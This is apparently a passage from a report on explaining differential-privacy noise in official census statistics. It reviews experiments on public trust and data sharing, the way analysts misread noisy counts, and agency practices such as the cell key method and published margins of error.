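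No published experiment appears to have shown people an official count with deliberate noise and measured their trust in it. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, list the question as open, but expect that noise may lower data users' trust, especially where the agency kept its earlier methods secret, and may raise the trust of people who provide their data. The census dispute supports the first expectation, since many data users lost confidence in the bureau, but they also had to deal with a late announcement and faulty test files.

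The missing experiment would be easy to run. All participants would see the count "412 (range 396 to 428)". Half would be told that the range reflects households that did not answer, and the other half would be told that the agency changed the count at random to protect families' privacy. Some people in each half would also read a politician's claim that the figure is fake. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 people in each group.

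### Explaining noise to the people who are counted

In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) tested whether explanations of differential privacy affect people's willingness to share their own information. They asked 1,208 Americans to imagine that a group wanted their salary or medical records for research. Some read nothing about privacy protection, and the others read one of six descriptions based on 76 collected from companies, newspapers and academic papers. None of the descriptions made people clearly more or less willing to share.

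In the description closest to a census note, the method "injects statistical noise into collected data". Its estimated effect on willingness to share data was almost zero, but each group had only about 170 people. If half of the people who read no description were willing to share their data, the true proportion among those who read about noise could be from about 38% to 60%. The study therefore shows that the word "noise" does not cause mass refusal, but it does not rule out a smaller drop in willingness.

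The first of the two surveys in the same paper helps explain the lack of effect. Of 1,216 people asked which leaks they would want to know more about before sharing their data, 60% chose the group passing it to another organization, 52% chose hackers, and 41% chose published charts revealing their information. Noise in published tables prevents only the last kind of leak. Among people worried about hackers, those told there was no such risk had about three times the odds of sharing as those told the risk was high. Among people worried about published charts, the same reassurance made no clear difference.

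Explanations can also lead people to expect too much protection. Four of the six descriptions made people more likely to believe that hackers could not get their information. That belief is correct when a phone adds noise before sending the data, as some Apple and Google products do, but wrong for a census, because the agency has to store the real answers. If someone later broke into its computers, the agency would seem to have broken a promise.

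*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) tested a short table meant to prevent this mistake by listing who could and could not see a patient's records. The study showed 698 people the table alone or combined with other texts, or other texts without it. Readers of any version with the table answered about one more question out of five correctly than readers of a paragraph from earlier research. Combining the table with a sentence on how the protection works also roughly doubled the odds of a higher trust rating. This trust result is fragile, because only one of the seven versions clearly raised trust, and one such result would turn up by chance about 30% of the time. It also disappeared when the researchers added a metaphor to the same text. No version changed people's willingness to share.

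*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), an earlier experiment, found that people were more willing to share sensitive information when they were promised differential privacy. Cummings and colleagues point out that the experiment used longer descriptions, showed them again to people who had misunderstood, and excluded those who misunderstood twice. The promise may therefore reassure careful readers, but few people read a census leaflet carefully. Even in that experiment, 47 people, about a third of those who refused to share, said they distrusted the technique.

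Smart and colleagues interviewed 24 people before their survey, and a few understood the method as adding fake data. One compared it to "a shield up in front of me". The idea of fake data reassured this person as a patient, but it would alarm someone using the data to plan a hospital. Most residents of the invented town are in both positions, since they fill in the form and also want the school to be the right size.

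Americans have no settled preference between more useful statistics and more privacy. Census Bureau researchers Fobia, Childs and colleagues (2019) emailed a pilot survey to 20,000 households and received 727 usable responses, reported in *Respondent Understanding of Disclosure Avoidance*. Of the respondents, 36% would share information to make government statistics more useful, 27% would rather keep it private even if the statistics were less useful, and 30% agreed equally with both. More than half misunderstood a question about re-identification (working out who a record belongs to), so their answers on privacy should be read with caution too.

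Explaining the noise will probably not persuade many more people to return census forms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Evaluation* found no strong link between people's privacy concerns and whether they answered online, on paper or by phone. It provides less evidence about people who never answered. Too much reassurance may even do harm. *Communicating Privacy to the Public* (Hawes, 2023), by a Census Bureau statistician, cites 1992 research in which elaborate promises of confidentiality led people to expect sensitive or unpleasant questions.

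### What data users do with a noisy figure

The best evidence on people who work with such figures comes from a study of Wikipedia's readership data. The foundation that runs Wikipedia publishes two protected versions of the number of readers of each page by country. One rounds each count up to the next hundred, and the other adds noise, with a 95% range of about 36 either side. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues wrote a plain guide to each version and watched 15 experienced data analysts use both.

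Fourteen of the 15 people could give the range for a single count, which they only had to copy from the guide. Only three could give the range around a page's average over ten days. Averaging partly cancels the errors from noise, so their range shrinks from 36 to about 11 either side, while the range from rounding up stays as wide as before. Several people thought the errors would keep adding up.

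Combining noisy counts increases the error in their total but reduces the error in their average. If ten towns each have noise with a standard deviation of 8, the total number of children may be off by about 50, and the average per town by about 5. A newspaper could easily confuse the two, so an agency should publish ranges for the sums and averages that people use most, or a calculator that works them out. Triedman and colleagues recommend software that tracks the noise through each step of an analysis. This is possible even for complicated figures. *How does noise protection affect the accuracy of life expectancy* (2025) derives a formula for the error that one European noise method adds to life expectancy and compares it with simulations for three regions.

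The analysts found rounding easier to understand at first, but grew more comfortable with the noisy data as they worked because they knew how the errors were distributed. Several wrongly concluded that the more useful data must protect privacy less. One noted that a round number looks inexact, whereas with noise "you're giving me a specific number, but it's not... actually the specific number". The main weakness of printing a noisy count such as 412, with or without a range, is that it looks exact.

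The group was unusually easy to satisfy because its members already treated Wikipedia's counts as rough, knowing that automated visits and redirected pages distort them. Census users, by contrast, had believed their figures were exact, and boyd and Sarathy think this belief was central to the dispute. Economists may be more like the census users. *Disclosing Economists' Privacy Perspectives* (Williams, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed members of the American Economic Association. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, respondents were worried about noise and willing to tolerate little error from it.

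### What statistical offices print

The Census Bureau already publishes a margin of error with the estimates in its American Community Survey, so local planners have long had to deal with such margins. They cover only sampling error, and they use 90% confidence instead of 95%. At that level, the range for the invented town would be 399 to 425. An agency that publishes margins for both sampling error and noise should use the same confidence level for each, because a 95% margin for noise beside a 90% margin for sampling error would make the noise look larger by comparison than it is.

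Under the 2018 edition of the UK's Code of Practice for Statistics, producers should explain to users the bias and uncertainty in their methods and indicate the likely scale of each, so a vague caveat is not enough. The code applies to any limitation that comes from the method, including noise.

Some European offices use noise that never changes a count by more than a set limit. For the 2021 censuses, the joint body of Europe's statistical offices recommended one such method, the *cell key method*, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics devised. With a limit of 5, an agency could say that 412 is certainly within 5 of its own count, which readers may find easier than a 95% range. The method looks up the random amount in a fixed table, so the same group of people always gets the same noise, and two published tables can't give different figures for the same children.

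Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, explains why limiting the size of the noise rules out the strict form of differential privacy. Suppose someone knows of 411 children in the town and wants to know whether there is one more. If the noise never exceeds 5, a published figure of 417 would prove that there is. Bach, who works at the EU's statistical office, argues that an agency can keep this risk small if it decides in advance which tables to publish, and that unlimited noise damages census data too much. Others have claimed that an attacker could learn a good deal by averaging many related figures. Drechsler (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Government Agencies*, reports that most government agencies outside the US Census Bureau had been reluctant even to consider differential privacy.

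Australia also explains in a note to its census tables that the bureau has made small random adjustments to protect confidentiality, so the columns may not add up to the totals. The experiments never tested this kind of explanation, and the note doesn't give the size of the adjustments. For the invented town, an agency could combine such a note with a range: "The census counted between 396 and 428 children, with 412 as the best estimate. We changed the count slightly, at random, so that nobody can work out a family's answers." The evidence supports the first sentence fairly well, but the second rests on the judgment that people will take the news better from the agency than from a critic. *Final Report of the Web and In-Person Cognitive Testing* (Fobia, Eggleston and colleagues, 2018), a Census Bureau study of its own privacy messages, at least supports the plain wording, since it recommends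 avoiding vague and complex language.

### Before the figures come out

An agency that adjusts its noisy counts, for instance by raising negative ones to zero, should publish the unadjusted counts on the same day. The town of 412 would hardly change, but a hamlet with two children might appear as −6 in one file and 0 in the other, and only the −6 has a simple uncertainty range. General users still need the adjusted tables. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that most analysts lack the background or computing skills to correct for noise, even with the unadjusted file. The agency would have to state which file is official, to limit the confusion that lawyers feared in the US dispute.

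Users also need to hear about the method while they can still change it. More than a year after the US announcement, Data & Society's *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (2019) still warned that confusion over differential privacy could undermine trust in the bureau. Nanayakkara and Hullman recommend simulating the effects of the noise beforehand and agreeing with users on what the data must still be able to do. They cite a release of Israeli birth records for which the team set such criteria with the people involved. Triedman and colleagues report that some of those people felt the noisy records did not look protected, so the team also removed every unique record. This made the protection visible but added nothing to the mathematical guarantee.

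Preparing for an attack mostly means explaining the noise first. Bolsen and Druckman and Gretton and colleagues studied early warnings on other subjects, but together their results support having someone outside the agency give that explanation before the first release. Hawes likewise advises working with trusted groups and giving different audiences different amounts of detail.

The US bureau had such allies, though some spoke late. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* introduced plain-language materials that PRB and the bureau made together for data users. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Differential Privacy Explainer* (2025) came out in October 2025, more than four years after the redistricting data. In The Census Project's *Census 2020* (2025), published the same month, three statistical professionals defended the accuracy of the 2020 count against talk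 of fraud. Explanations from a civil rights coalition are unlikely to persuade the conservative groups that were suing the bureau. A defender from the critics' own party might do better, but Republican governors who defended the COVID-19 models in Kreps and Kriner's experiment persuaded hardly anyone.

The agency can also prepare its answers. For the invented town, it could say that the noise moved a typical count by about 6 children, that missed households probably caused a larger error, and that independent statisticians had checked the noise for bias. Only the independent check addresses a charge of rigging, and the agency has to arrange it before anyone makes the charge.
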